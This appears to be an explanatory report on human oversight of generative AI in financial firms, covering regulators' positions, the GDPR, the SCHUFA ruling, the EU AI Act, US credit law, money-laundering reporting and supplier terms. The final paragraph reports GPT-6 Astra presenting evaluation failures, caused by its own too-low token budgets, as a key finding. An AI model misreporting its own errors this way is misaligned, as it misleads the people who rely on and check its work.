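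The SFC allows flexibility where human review is impractical, as in the surveillance of communications. A firm may use a language model to screen its traders' messages for signs of misconduct, and the model won't flag most of them. To review every output, staff would have to read every message, which would defeat the purpose of using the model. It is more practical for staff to read the messages that the model flags, but they won't see misconduct that it misses unless they also read a sample of the unflagged messages.

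For banks, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) focused on whether the AI deals with customers. Its August 2024 circular on consumer protection asks banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of using generative AI with customers, so that a person retains control and the outputs are accurate and not misleading. It also expects banks to let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person, as far as practicable. The HKMA's position is stricter than that of the Financial Stability Board, whose main example of human-on-the-loop oversight is chatbots. The two positions are compatible if staff first approve the chatbot's answers, and the bank lets it answer alone only after enough of those answers have proved correct.

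US regulators have been less specific. The 2026 annual oversight report from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, suggests practices for firms to consider when using generative AI, including human review of model outputs with regular checks for errors and bias. It warns that AI agents may act without human validation and approval, and suggests that firms consider where to involve a person. The report creates no new legal requirements, so a software vendor overstates it by advertising that a product satisfies a FINRA rule on human approval of every AI output. A brokerage firm's existing duties, such as supervising its staff and its communications with the public, apply whether or not it uses AI.

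In April 2026, US banking regulators issued new guidance on model risk management, the process by which a financial firm validates, approves and monitors the models it relies on. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which leaves a gap when banks combine them with traditional models. If a language model extracts an applicant's income from tax forms and passes it to a traditional credit-scoring model, the guidance can apply to the scoring model but not to the language model. A careful bank would test both together, because an error in either could lead to the same wrong refusal.

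### When a review pays for itself

Supervisors have specified a form of oversight for only a few uses. For the others, a firm can begin by comparing the cost of review with the loss it would prevent. Let p be the chance that an AI output is wrong, c the cost of an error that takes effect, and d the detection rate, the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Without review, the expected loss per case is p × c. With review, only the missed errors cause a loss, so it falls to p × (1 − d) × c. Review therefore prevents an expected loss of p × d × c per case, and it is worthwhile when it costs less than that.

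Suppose that 2% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Review then prevents an error in 1.2% of cases, so it is worth $600 per case if an error costs $50,000 and $1.20 if an error costs $100. If a reviewer costs the firm $60 an hour, that pays for ten hours of work in the first case and 72 seconds in the second. The same bank may therefore reasonably send a large credit proposal to two experienced officers and let software correct small account fees by itself.

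The three MAS factors fit this calculation quite well. Impact largely determines c. Complexity affects p and d, because a more complicated system may fail more often and its errors may be harder to recognise. Reliance determines whether there is a reviewer at all. A firm that is unsure whether to rate impact as a 2 or a 3 may do better to estimate the cost of an error in dollars, even roughly.

Comparing the cost of a review with the losses it prevents can also help a firm decide how long the review should take. Suppose 2% of decisions contain an error. A four-minute check catches 20% of errors and costs $4, while a half-hour check catches 60% and costs $30. If an error costs $50,000, the short check prevents an average of $200 in losses per decision and the long one $600, so the firm gains $400 of protection for an extra $26. If an error costs $1,000, the short check prevents $4 in losses,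 which only covers its cost, and the long one prevents $12, which is $18 less than it costs.

The result depends on the accuracy of its estimates, and d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, is the easiest to get wrong. A manager who assumes that reviewers catch 90% of errors will value the review of a $50,000 decision at $900. If they catch only 10%, the review is worth $100. Firms need to measure d by testing reviewers on cases with known errors, because a reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of it.

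Reviewers also sometimes reject correct outputs. In the example, 98% of outputs are correct. If reviewers wrongly reverse 1% of those, and each reversal costs as much as an AI error, the average loss for a $50,000 decision is $490 per case, which leaves only $110 of the original $600. A wrongly rejected draft may take only a few minutes to rewrite, but a wrongly rejected trade or insurance claim can be expensive.

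### What the calculation leaves out

How easily an error can be undone affects when a decision should be reviewed, as well as how much to spend on the review. A payment that might go to a fraudster needs a check before it goes out, while a loan refusal could go to a reviewer the following morning, provided that the bank can withdraw it before the applicant gives up. The formula does not capture this difference in timing, because it gives the same answer for a fraudulent payment and a wrongly refused loan if their average cost is the same.

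A firm's legal duties don't depend on how much an error would cost it. If the law gives a customer the right to a human review, or requires the firm to report a suspicion of money laundering, the firm must comply even if an error would cost it only $100. The stakes should determine the form of oversight only where the law leaves the firm a choice.

The formula also treats each case separately, although one fault in an AI system can affect thousands. An error rate of 2% across 10,000 cases produces 200 errors, which cost $20,000 at $100 each. If the errors are unrelated, the firm deals with 200 small complaints. If they all come from a single misread rule, the firm may have to search its records for affected customers, compensate them and explain the fault to its supervisory authority, which can cost far more than $20,000. But a common cause also makes it more valuable to find an error, because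 a reviewer who catches the first one may allow the firm to prevent the other 199. Reviewing a small sample can therefore be worthwhile even when reviewing every case isn't.

Finally, the firm may count only its own costs, although customers bear much of the harm. When a bank wrongly refuses the bakery, it loses the profit on one small loan, while the bakery may lose the lease on a second shop. Suppose the mistake costs the bank $100 and the bakery $5,000. Review is worth $1.20 to the bank alone, but $61.20 if it counts both losses. The bank and the public would therefore reach different decisions from the same formula. This difference is probably the best argument for supervisors to require review in some cases.

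### Six uses and the form each needs

The supervisors' assignments in the table below come from Hong Kong, where the SFC and the HKMA linked particular uses to human review. The others are inferences from severity, reversibility and the cost of review, and a firm in different circumstances could reasonably choose differently.

A summary of a new rule is the easiest case to oversee, because a compliance officer can read the rule herself and nothing happens until she acts. According to ASIFMA, the MAS draft also excluded tools that summarise research papers from its fuller process and would have required only basic policies for them. ASIFMA found the exclusion unclear and suggested closer attention for tools that can generate content for clients. That distinction is sensible, since a summary for an analyst becomes investment research once the firm sends it to investors.

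It is harder to decide how much oversight loan refusals need. A bank can reverse them, and full review is slow, but the harm to an applicant can be large and the bank bears little of it. With small refunds, neither side can lose much, so staff can cap each refund and the daily total instead of approving refunds one by one. They still need to check a sample, because an AI agent that is wrong about one kind of fee will probably be wrong about it for every customer.

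| Use of generative AI | Form of oversight | Where the assignment comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a new rule for compliance staff | Advisory-only use | Inference |
| Preparing investment research or recommendations for clients | Human-in-the-loop | Supervisor (SFC) |
| Answering bank customers, in the early stage of use | Human-in-the-loop | Supervisor (HKMA) |
| Screening staff messages for misconduct | Human-on-the-loop, with staff reading flagged messages and a sample of the rest | Inference; the SFC allows flexibility but this form is one way to use it |
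| Refusing a small-business loan | Human-in-the-loop | Inference |
| Refunding small account fees | Human-in-command, with checks on a sample | Inference |

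## What the law requires when a decision binds a customer or goes to an authority

Statutes and court rulings determine some of the oversight required for loan refusals and reports to the authorities, regardless of what a review would cost. Under European data protection law, the requirements depend on whether a person really took part in the decision. American credit law has no such test, but it requires lenders to give the true reasons for a refusal, however they made the decision.

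The European and British rules on automated decisions protect people, not companies. If the bakery that applied for £80,000 is a limited company, the rules don't cover its application, although they may cover a score the bank gives the owner because she guarantees the loan. If she trades in her own name instead, the refusal is legally a decision about her.

### When a credit score is the decision

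Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it, or the customer explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can ask for human intervention, present their case and contest the decision.

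In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed much of the gap left by the word "solely". Before then, if a credit bureau calculated a score and a loan officer signed the refusal, the bureau could argue that it had decided nothing, and the bank could say that its officer had made the decision. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit bureau involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

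The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated, so the case depended on how much the score affected the applicant. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score was low. On those facts, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA, and the applicant would have had to seek an explanation from a bank that generally didn't have one.

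The officer's signature on a refusal therefore doesn't protect the bureau if the officer almost always follows the score. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if no customer invokes it. A firm breaks the law the first time it automates a decision without meeting one of the exceptions. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

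The ruling's reach is less clear. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. A bank whose officers often reach a different result after reading the accounts may fall outside the ruling, but the Court did not say how often this must happen. Since reviewers tend to defer to scores, such a bank would need records to prove that its officers don't defer to them.

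The ruling also concerned a separate company that sold scores to lenders. The Court's broad reading of "decision" could plausibly cover a supplier's language model that writes "refuse" at the end of a credit memo, if the bank follows nearly all of its recommendations. The effect on the applicant is the same whether the output is a number or a paragraph. If a bank runs its own model, the more direct question is whether its officer really decides.

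### The right to an explanation

A customer can contest a refusal only if she knows what it was based on. For automated decisions, the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and a second case settled what that means. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on its ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, describes a mobile operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment.

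The Court held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. It may help to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data.

Under the bank's rule, the bakery's £4,000 a month supports total repayments of up to £3,200 a month, and the new loan would take £1,600 of that. The bank could therefore tell the owner that it counted £2,400 in existing repayments and would have approved the loan if those had been £1,600 or less.

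The bank can easily write that explanation if ordinary software calculated the ratio from a stored list of debts. Writing it is much harder if a language model read the documents and made the decision itself, because the model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. An officer who approved the refusal without opening the file can't supply the real reasons either.

A firm can no longer withhold the information just by claiming that it is a trade secret. If the firm considers it protected, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. National law can't impose a general rule against access to trade secrets. A bank that buys its credit model should therefore make sure its contract requires the supplier to provide what an authority may demand.

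### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The change took full effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

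In most circumstances, a British bank can now refuse the bakery's loan without human review. It must then tell the owner about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if an officer is meaningfully involved from the start. A bank with a nominal reviewer still needs them, but may never set them up because it believes it has a human in the loop.

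The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although the government can issue regulations that settle whether particular arrangements qualify. Under the same section's rules for the intelligence services, a decision is not entirely automated if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Parliament chose stricter wording for banks, which suggests that an "approve" button isn't enough for a loan. An officer who has four minutes and a summary has an opportunity to reject the proposal, but probably not meaningful involvement.

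A firm still generally can't base an automated decision, even partly, on sensitive data such as health or trade union membership unless the customer explicitly consents or the law provides a strong public-interest ground. This restriction matters more for language models than for older credit scores, because when a language model processes a year of bank statements, payments to a clinic or a union may influence its answer without anyone having planned it.

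The other restriction affects work against financial crime. The Act bars a firm from making a significant decision solely by automated means if it processes the data on the new legal ground of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes the prevention of crime. If a bank relied on that ground to close an account because it suspected the customer of money laundering, a person would have to be meaningfully involved in the decision. The bank could rely on a different ground, but would have to show that the ground applied.

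### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves and imposes its strictest duties on uses it classifies as high-risk. The Act's list of these uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems that assess risk and set prices for people's life and health insurance. The list does not include motor insurance, home insurance or trading, and it expressly excludes financial fraud detection. FINOS's *Regulatory Compliance and Oversight*, part of an industry guide to AI risks, is therefore wrong to give fraud detection as an example of a high-risk use.

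The European Commission's *Article 14* places the duty of human oversight mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, here the bank that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them.

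Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person to approve each loan refusal. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for credit. A lender could therefore meet the Act's oversight duty by having a supervisor monitor automatic refusals, yet still break Article 22 if none of its exceptions applied.

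The duty on automation bias is also weaker than it sounds. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, found that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A supplier could warn about over-reliance on every screen, but it cannot control whether the bank gives its officer 120 files a day. Article 26 partly fills this gap, since an officer without time to open the accounts arguably lacks the support that the article requires.

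These duties don't yet bind lenders or insurers. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that firms could use to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, shows that these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

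Under the amended Act, if a bank puts a credit-scoring system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. A conventional scorecard could remain exempt for years, but a system built on a language model probably won't, because suppliers often replace their models. However, authorities and courts have not yet settled whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

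General-purpose models raise a further difficulty because their suppliers don't build them specifically for credit scoring. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, draft Commission guidance provides that the supplier of such a system should consistently rule out high-risk uses in its documentation, marketing and contracts to avoid the high-risk duties. A bank that uses the system to assess borrowers anyway can legally become its provider and take on the design and testing duties. A supplier that clearly ruled out conversion to high-risk use doesn't have to hand over its technical documentation. The bank would still have to show that people can oversee the system, even if it can't examine how the system works.

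Once the duties apply, national financial supervisors will generally enforce them on banks and insurers. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Until the duties apply, a European lender with a nominal reviewer risks a penalty under the GDPR, but not under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

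In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply whenever a lender refuses credit, whether an officer, a scorecard or a language model produced the refusal. They also cover business borrowers, so they would protect the bakery even if it were a company, although the notice rules for businesses differ. The lender must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either give specific reasons or explain how to request them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough.

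If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau that supplied the report and tell the applicant she can dispute errors in it. FINOS lists both laws among those that still bind lenders after the banking regulators left generative AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk management.

These laws don't require a person to take part in the refusal, so having a merely nominal reviewer doesn't break them. But the stated reasons must be the ones that actually led to the refusal. Suppose a language model refuses the bakery because it counted a loan twice, then drafts a letter citing the bakery's short trading history. The letter breaks the law because that wasn't the reason for the refusal, even though it sounds plausible and the officer approves it. A letter citing excessive existing debt would give the true reason, even though the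 debt figure was wrong.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these duties to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a lender can't excuse missing reasons by pointing to the complexity of its model. In 2023 it added that a lender can't tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if the real one is different or more specific. The circulars interpreted existing law, so a lender owes specific and accurate reasons under the Act and Regulation B whether or not the bureau stands by its interpretation.

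### A suspicious activity report from alert to filing

When the decision goes to an authority, the customer usually never learns of it, and the law relies on people inside the firm. Suppose a used-car dealer with an account at a British bank receives nine transfers of just under £10,000 in two weeks and sends most of the money abroad the next day. Monitoring software raises an alert. A language model can then safely do much of the work, such as collecting the dealer's account history, company records and earlier alerts for an investigator.

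The next step is to close the alert or take it further. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff must report internally if they know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds to. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that suspicion requires only a more than fanciful possibility. Nine transfers just below a round number could easily meet that test, even if an innocent explanation is more likely.

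In law, a model can't hold a suspicion or commit an offence by ignoring one. If it closes the dealer's alert by itself, there may be no employee who saw the transfers and failed to report them. Removing people from this step therefore moves the legal risk from the investigator to the bank, which must still monitor customers' transactions and maintain adequate controls under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017.

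If an investigator keeps the case open, the model can draft the narrative, which explains who moved the money, when and how, and why it looks suspicious. She has to check each statement against the records. A draft that wrongly links the dealer to a sanctioned company would mislead the police, and one that leaves out the transfers abroad could lead her colleagues to conclude that there is nothing to report.

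Her internal report goes to the nominated officer, usually called the money laundering reporting officer, who decides whether to file. If the report gives the officer knowledge, suspicion or reasonable grounds for suspicion, the officer must make a disclosure to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. Failing to do so is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A model may recommend an answer, but the officer remains responsible for the decision. An officer who clicks "no report" without reading the file may still have had reasonable grounds for suspicion, because the facts were in it.

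The bank may also need the agency's consent before making a payment, and the agency then has seven working days to respond. During that time the dealer may ask the bank's chatbot why his money hasn't moved. Telling him about the report could be a criminal offence known as tipping off, so a chatbot that can read the case file is dangerous even if it can't file reports or close cases.

In the United States, the bank itself is responsible for filing suspicious activity reports, and it chooses who decides whether to file. For other filings in Britain, such as a bank's regular reports on its capital, the firm is responsible for what it submits. It is a crime there to knowingly or recklessly give the financial regulators materially false information. A manager who signs a filing that a model drafted, without checking any of its figures, runs some risk that a court would call this reckless.

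### Who answers for an error

The firm that made the decision is held responsible first, although it may recover some of its losses from the AI supplier if their contract allows. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the credit bureau may also be responsible, because its score counts as a decision in its own right.

Britain also holds individuals responsible, through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each senior manager has a written statement of the business areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only if it can show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Financial Conduct Authority cited both this regime and the Consumer Duty in its 2024 account of how existing rules apply to AI. The Consumer Duty requires firms to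 act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

A senior manager must know roughly how the lending system works, who checks it and how often it is wrong, though she doesn't have to review loan applications herself. If she approved automatic refusals without ever asking for an error rate, she would find it hard to show that she took reasonable steps. A nominal reviewer would not help her much, because it was her job to find out whether the reviewer was actually checking the decisions.

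No AI case has yet set the standard, but an earlier technology failure shows how it might work. In 2018, many TSB customers lost access to their money when the bank moved their accounts to a new computer platform. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier was ready to operate the platform. Most firms in the 2026 British survey relied mainly on their AI suppliers' own assurances, so the case should concern managers in the same position today.

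The regulators' conduct rules require most staff at British financial firms, not just senior managers, to act with due skill, care and diligence. This applies to a loan officer who approves refusals without reading them. If her manager gave her four minutes for each file, it would be unfair to blame her alone. The regime makes it harder for the firm to do so, because the manager has to justify that pace.

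### A chatbot's promise

A firm can also become liable when nobody has made a decision. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned advice that the airline's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt, a customer whose grandmother had just died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to pay.

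Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the information its chatbot gave Moffatt, and in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

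The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was tiny. But English law also recognises liability for careless statements on which a customer reasonably relies, and such statements can cost financial customers much more. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells a borrower that she can repay her mortgage early without a charge, she may sell investments to do so before any employee learns of the conversation. The answer changes nothing in the bank's systems, so the bank might have classed the chatbot as advisory.

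Labelling the chatbot as AI may not solve this. Since August 2026, firms in the EU have had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the AI Act's amendments did not postpone this duty. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer because it appeared on the airline's own website, and his case did not depend on whether he thought he was talking to a person. A bank's customer has the same reason to trust what she reads on the bank's website.

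## Where advisory use in research and drafting is accepted

Much of the text financial firms generate with AI goes to colleagues, and firms check it far more lightly than they would a chatbot's answers to customers. Bagattini and colleagues asked the experts at the 2024 workshop where language models could most help financial decision-making. The experts most often mentioned summarising and managing documents, followed by research before a decision. Firms now widely accept the use of AI to summarise company filings and rules, search internal policies, and write first drafts of memos, reports and notes on money-laundering alerts.

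Most of these uses, like summarizing a new rule, are easy to oversee because a qualified person can check the text and nothing takes effect until she acts. Errors are also easy to reverse. If a compliance officer finds that a summary left out an exemption, she corrects her memo and loses only an hour or two. This is true only if she finds the error before anyone acts on the memo, so the case for light controls depends on her checking.

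This reasoning applies less well to searches of internal policies. Suppose an employee who doesn't know the policy asks the firm's assistant whether she may accept a £200 dinner from a supplier, and nobody else will check the answer. A mistake does little harm, because she can declare the dinner afterwards. But if she asks whether she may buy shares in a client company, a wrong answer could lead her to place the order a minute later and break the firm's dealing rules. The firm can reasonably let the assistant answer the first question with a link to the relevant clause, and have it send the second to the compliance team.

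Using generative AI to draft alert notes is acceptable as long as the investigator works from the transactions themselves when deciding whether to take the case further.

Light controls still include some checks on the tool itself. IQ-EQ's *Use of generative AI language models by financial institutions* (2025), a guide from a compliance services firm, treats extracting information for staff as an administrative use that poses no material threat to a firm's operations. But it recommends that firms check the supplier's terms before deploying a model, because some suppliers may use prompts as training data. A banker who pastes details of an unannounced merger into a public chatbot to get a summary therefore risks a serious breach of confidentiality, even if the summary is accurate.

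### A research note from question to publication

Suppose a brokerage analyst covers a supermarket chain, and clients want to know whether it can keep paying its dividend. She writes down the question and her provisional answer before she opens the AI tool. The wording of the question matters because a model asked "Is the dividend safe?" may select different evidence from one asked "What could force a cut?"

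The tool then finds the annual report, recent trading statements and a transcript of the company's last call with investors. She checks these sources first, confirming that the annual report is the latest one, removing a news story that only repeats a press release, and adding the terms of the company's bank loans, which the search missed. This takes about ten minutes, and any gap she leaves in the sources will carry through to the finished note.

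Next, the model extracts the figures. The company generated £520 million in cash from its operations and spent £310 million on stores and equipment, leaving £210 million. The dividend costs £150 million, so the remaining cash covers it 1.4 times, which the model's summary describes as comfortable.

The analyst now follows the links to the accounts, where all three figures match, and repeats the calculation in a spreadsheet. She also reads the rest of the cash flow statement and finds £80 million of lease repayments on the company's stores, listed further down under financing. The company has to make those payments to keep its stores, so it has £130 million available, enough to cover about 87% of the dividend. The model extracted every figure correctly, and she found the problem because she read beyond the linked lines.

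She forms the opinion herself. The company could borrow the missing £20 million, sell a few stores or cut the dividend, and she judges which is most likely from what its managers have promised and how they behaved in earlier bad years. She concludes that the dividend is at risk, then asks the model for the best arguments against her conclusion.

Some evidence suggests that models are useful critics. CFA Institute's *Outperformed by AI* (2025) describes a test of six models against the consensus of professional analysts on three companies. In many cases the models identified risks and strategic gaps that the analysts had missed. The sample was very small, and each company was the stock that analysts rated most highly in its region, so the consensus probably contained little criticism. The test is better evidence for asking a model to challenge a recommendation than for letting it write one.

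The model then turns her notes into a four-page draft, which she rewrites. She compares each factual sentence with its source and each judgement with her notes, because a model can easily change "may cut the dividend" to "will probably cut the dividend" when it tidies a paragraph. A supervising analyst who hasn't worked on the note checks that the recommendation follows from the figures. He needs the accounts as well as the note, because he can't easily tell from a fluent note what is missing. Finally, a compliance officer checks the disclosures, such as whether the firm also advises the supermarket.

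Up to this point, the firm could have fixed any error with some rewriting. Once it publishes the note, clients may trade on it within minutes, and a correction the next day won't reverse those trades.

### The same summary outside the firm

The model's first summary, which described a comfortable dividend, was low-risk while only the analyst could see it. If a salesperson forwarded it to 50 pension funds, it would become research for clients, which Hong Kong's SFC treats as high-risk. The funds wouldn't know that nobody had checked the leases, and they might buy the shares because the summary came from a brokerage firm.

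MinterEllison's *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 circular, blames incorrect information on the firm that failed to verify it, not on the model. A firm planning a high-risk use must also follow the SFC's notification rules, and the SFC encourages it to discuss its plans with them.

Staff can move from internal to client-facing use without noticing. At the 2024 workshop, firms were concentrating on uses that included condensing reports into shorter or simpler text for clients, as well as classifying and searching documents for internal purposes. The same tool can do all of these, so a firm that approves it for internal summaries has to make clear that the approval covers only those. It could label each summary as unchecked and block staff from forwarding it outside the firm. A salesperson could still read a summary to a client over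 the phone, so it makes sense to train the sales team as well as the analysts.

### What AI suppliers demand

A firm that builds on an outside model must also follow the supplier's terms, which can be stricter than the law. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a firm that uses Claude for certain high-risk recommendations must have a qualified person meaningfully review each one before it reaches the individual as advice or becomes a decision. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, a licence if the law requires one, and the authority to change the output. The firm must also tell the individual that it used AI, but needn't name the model.

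In finance, these requirements cover personalised recommendations to buy, sell or hold specific investments, and advice on a person's own taxes. They also apply to approving or refusing loans, setting loan amounts or rates, producing credit scores for those decisions, pricing insurance, and deciding insurance claims. Internal drafting, research and summarising are exempt unless the text is itself the recommendation the firm delivers. Anthropic's ban on surveillance also allows anti-money-laundering screening of accounts whose holders have agreed to it.

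Anthropic and the SFC call for human review in different cases. The supermarket note gives every client the same recommendation, so it probably isn't personalised, and Anthropic's terms wouldn't require the review that the SFC expects. For loans, Anthropic is stricter than British law, which now lets a bank refuse most applicants automatically if it provides safeguards afterwards. A qualified person must review Claude's recommendation first, even when the bank intends to approve the loan. Anthropic waives this review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but not for loans.

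Anthropic exempts fixed rules that the model applies without any judgement about the individual, and a bank might argue that it refused the bakery under such a rule. The exemption covers dividing the bakery's available cash by its repayments, but probably not deciding whether entries in two documents refer to the same loan, which is where the model went wrong.

Anthropic previously limited its high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see. The current terms also protect people who are the subject of a decision, so a bank can't avoid the requirements by keeping the model's text internal.

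OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are less detailed. They forbid OpenAI's customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including credit, insurance and other financial activities. The ban covers submissions as well as decisions and transactions, so it could plausibly apply to an agent that files a suspicious activity report by itself. The policies also bar firms from offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

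But OpenAI doesn't define human review, and its policies contain no general duty to tell customers about the AI. A bank whose officer approves refusals without opening the files could more easily claim to comply with OpenAI's terms than with Anthropic's, which call for meaningful review by someone qualified.

These terms also protect the suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how AI companies use such disclaimers to shift liability to users. Either supplier can cut off a firm that breaks its rules, a serious threat to a bank that runs its lending on one model. However, a supplier can't easily see whether a loan officer read the accounts before she clicked "approve", so its terms are a poor substitute for the bank's own checks.

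### Evidence on speed and quality

Accounting offers some of the best field evidence on AI assistance with routine financial work. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) examines how generative AI affects accountants' productivity and the quality of financial reports, using a survey of 277 accountants and hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used AI bookkeeping software.

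Firms that used generative AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. Their accountants supported 55% more clients a week and moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as quality checks and talking to clients. Their ledgers became 12% more detailed, for example by splitting payroll into bonuses and benefits. More detailed ledgers aren't necessarily more accurate, because the software can put an expense in the wrong category, such as recording a client lunch as a staff benefit.

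The accounting firms had chosen to use AI, so part of the gain may come from better management or keener staff. Choi and Xie recognised this problem when they registered the project, and planned an experiment that would randomly choose which accountants received AI help.

Accountants tended to follow the software even when it suggested conflicting categories for a transaction. Murray (2025) reported in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* that senior accountants were more likely to step in when the software's confidence was low, while junior staff more often accepted even answers it had flagged as uncertain. In the survey, 62% of accountants worried about AI errors, so general awareness of the risk is evidently not enough. Firms often give first drafts to junior staff, who may be the least able to check what a model adds to them.

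The work of financial analysts is closer to the supermarket note. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) treats the 2023 arrival of generative AI in FactSet, a financial data service, as a natural experiment. In the paper's September 2026 version, reports associated with FactSet drew on 26% more distinct sources, covered a 24% broader range of topics, used 21% more analytical methods and were timelier. But the analysts' relative forecast accuracy fell when they had more information to process. A machine-learning model given the same observable inputs showed no similar decline, which suggests that the analysts had useful information but struggled to combine it.

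The size of this effect is uncertain. In the first version of their paper, Xue and colleagues reported that the number of sources rose by 40% and forecast errors by 59%. They have since lowered the 40% figure and described the loss of accuracy more narrowly. Even so, a longer and better-sourced note can contain a worse forecast, so managers risk misjudging a research team if they go by how thorough its reports look.

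Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested recent ones on its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

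A draft that meets 65% of the requirements can save time, but someone has to find the requirements it misses. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra was asked to evaluate other models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text they can process or produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An AI model used in finance could make the same kind of mistake by reporting a gap in a data feed as a fall in sales, and a reader who saw only the finished text would have little reason to doubt it.

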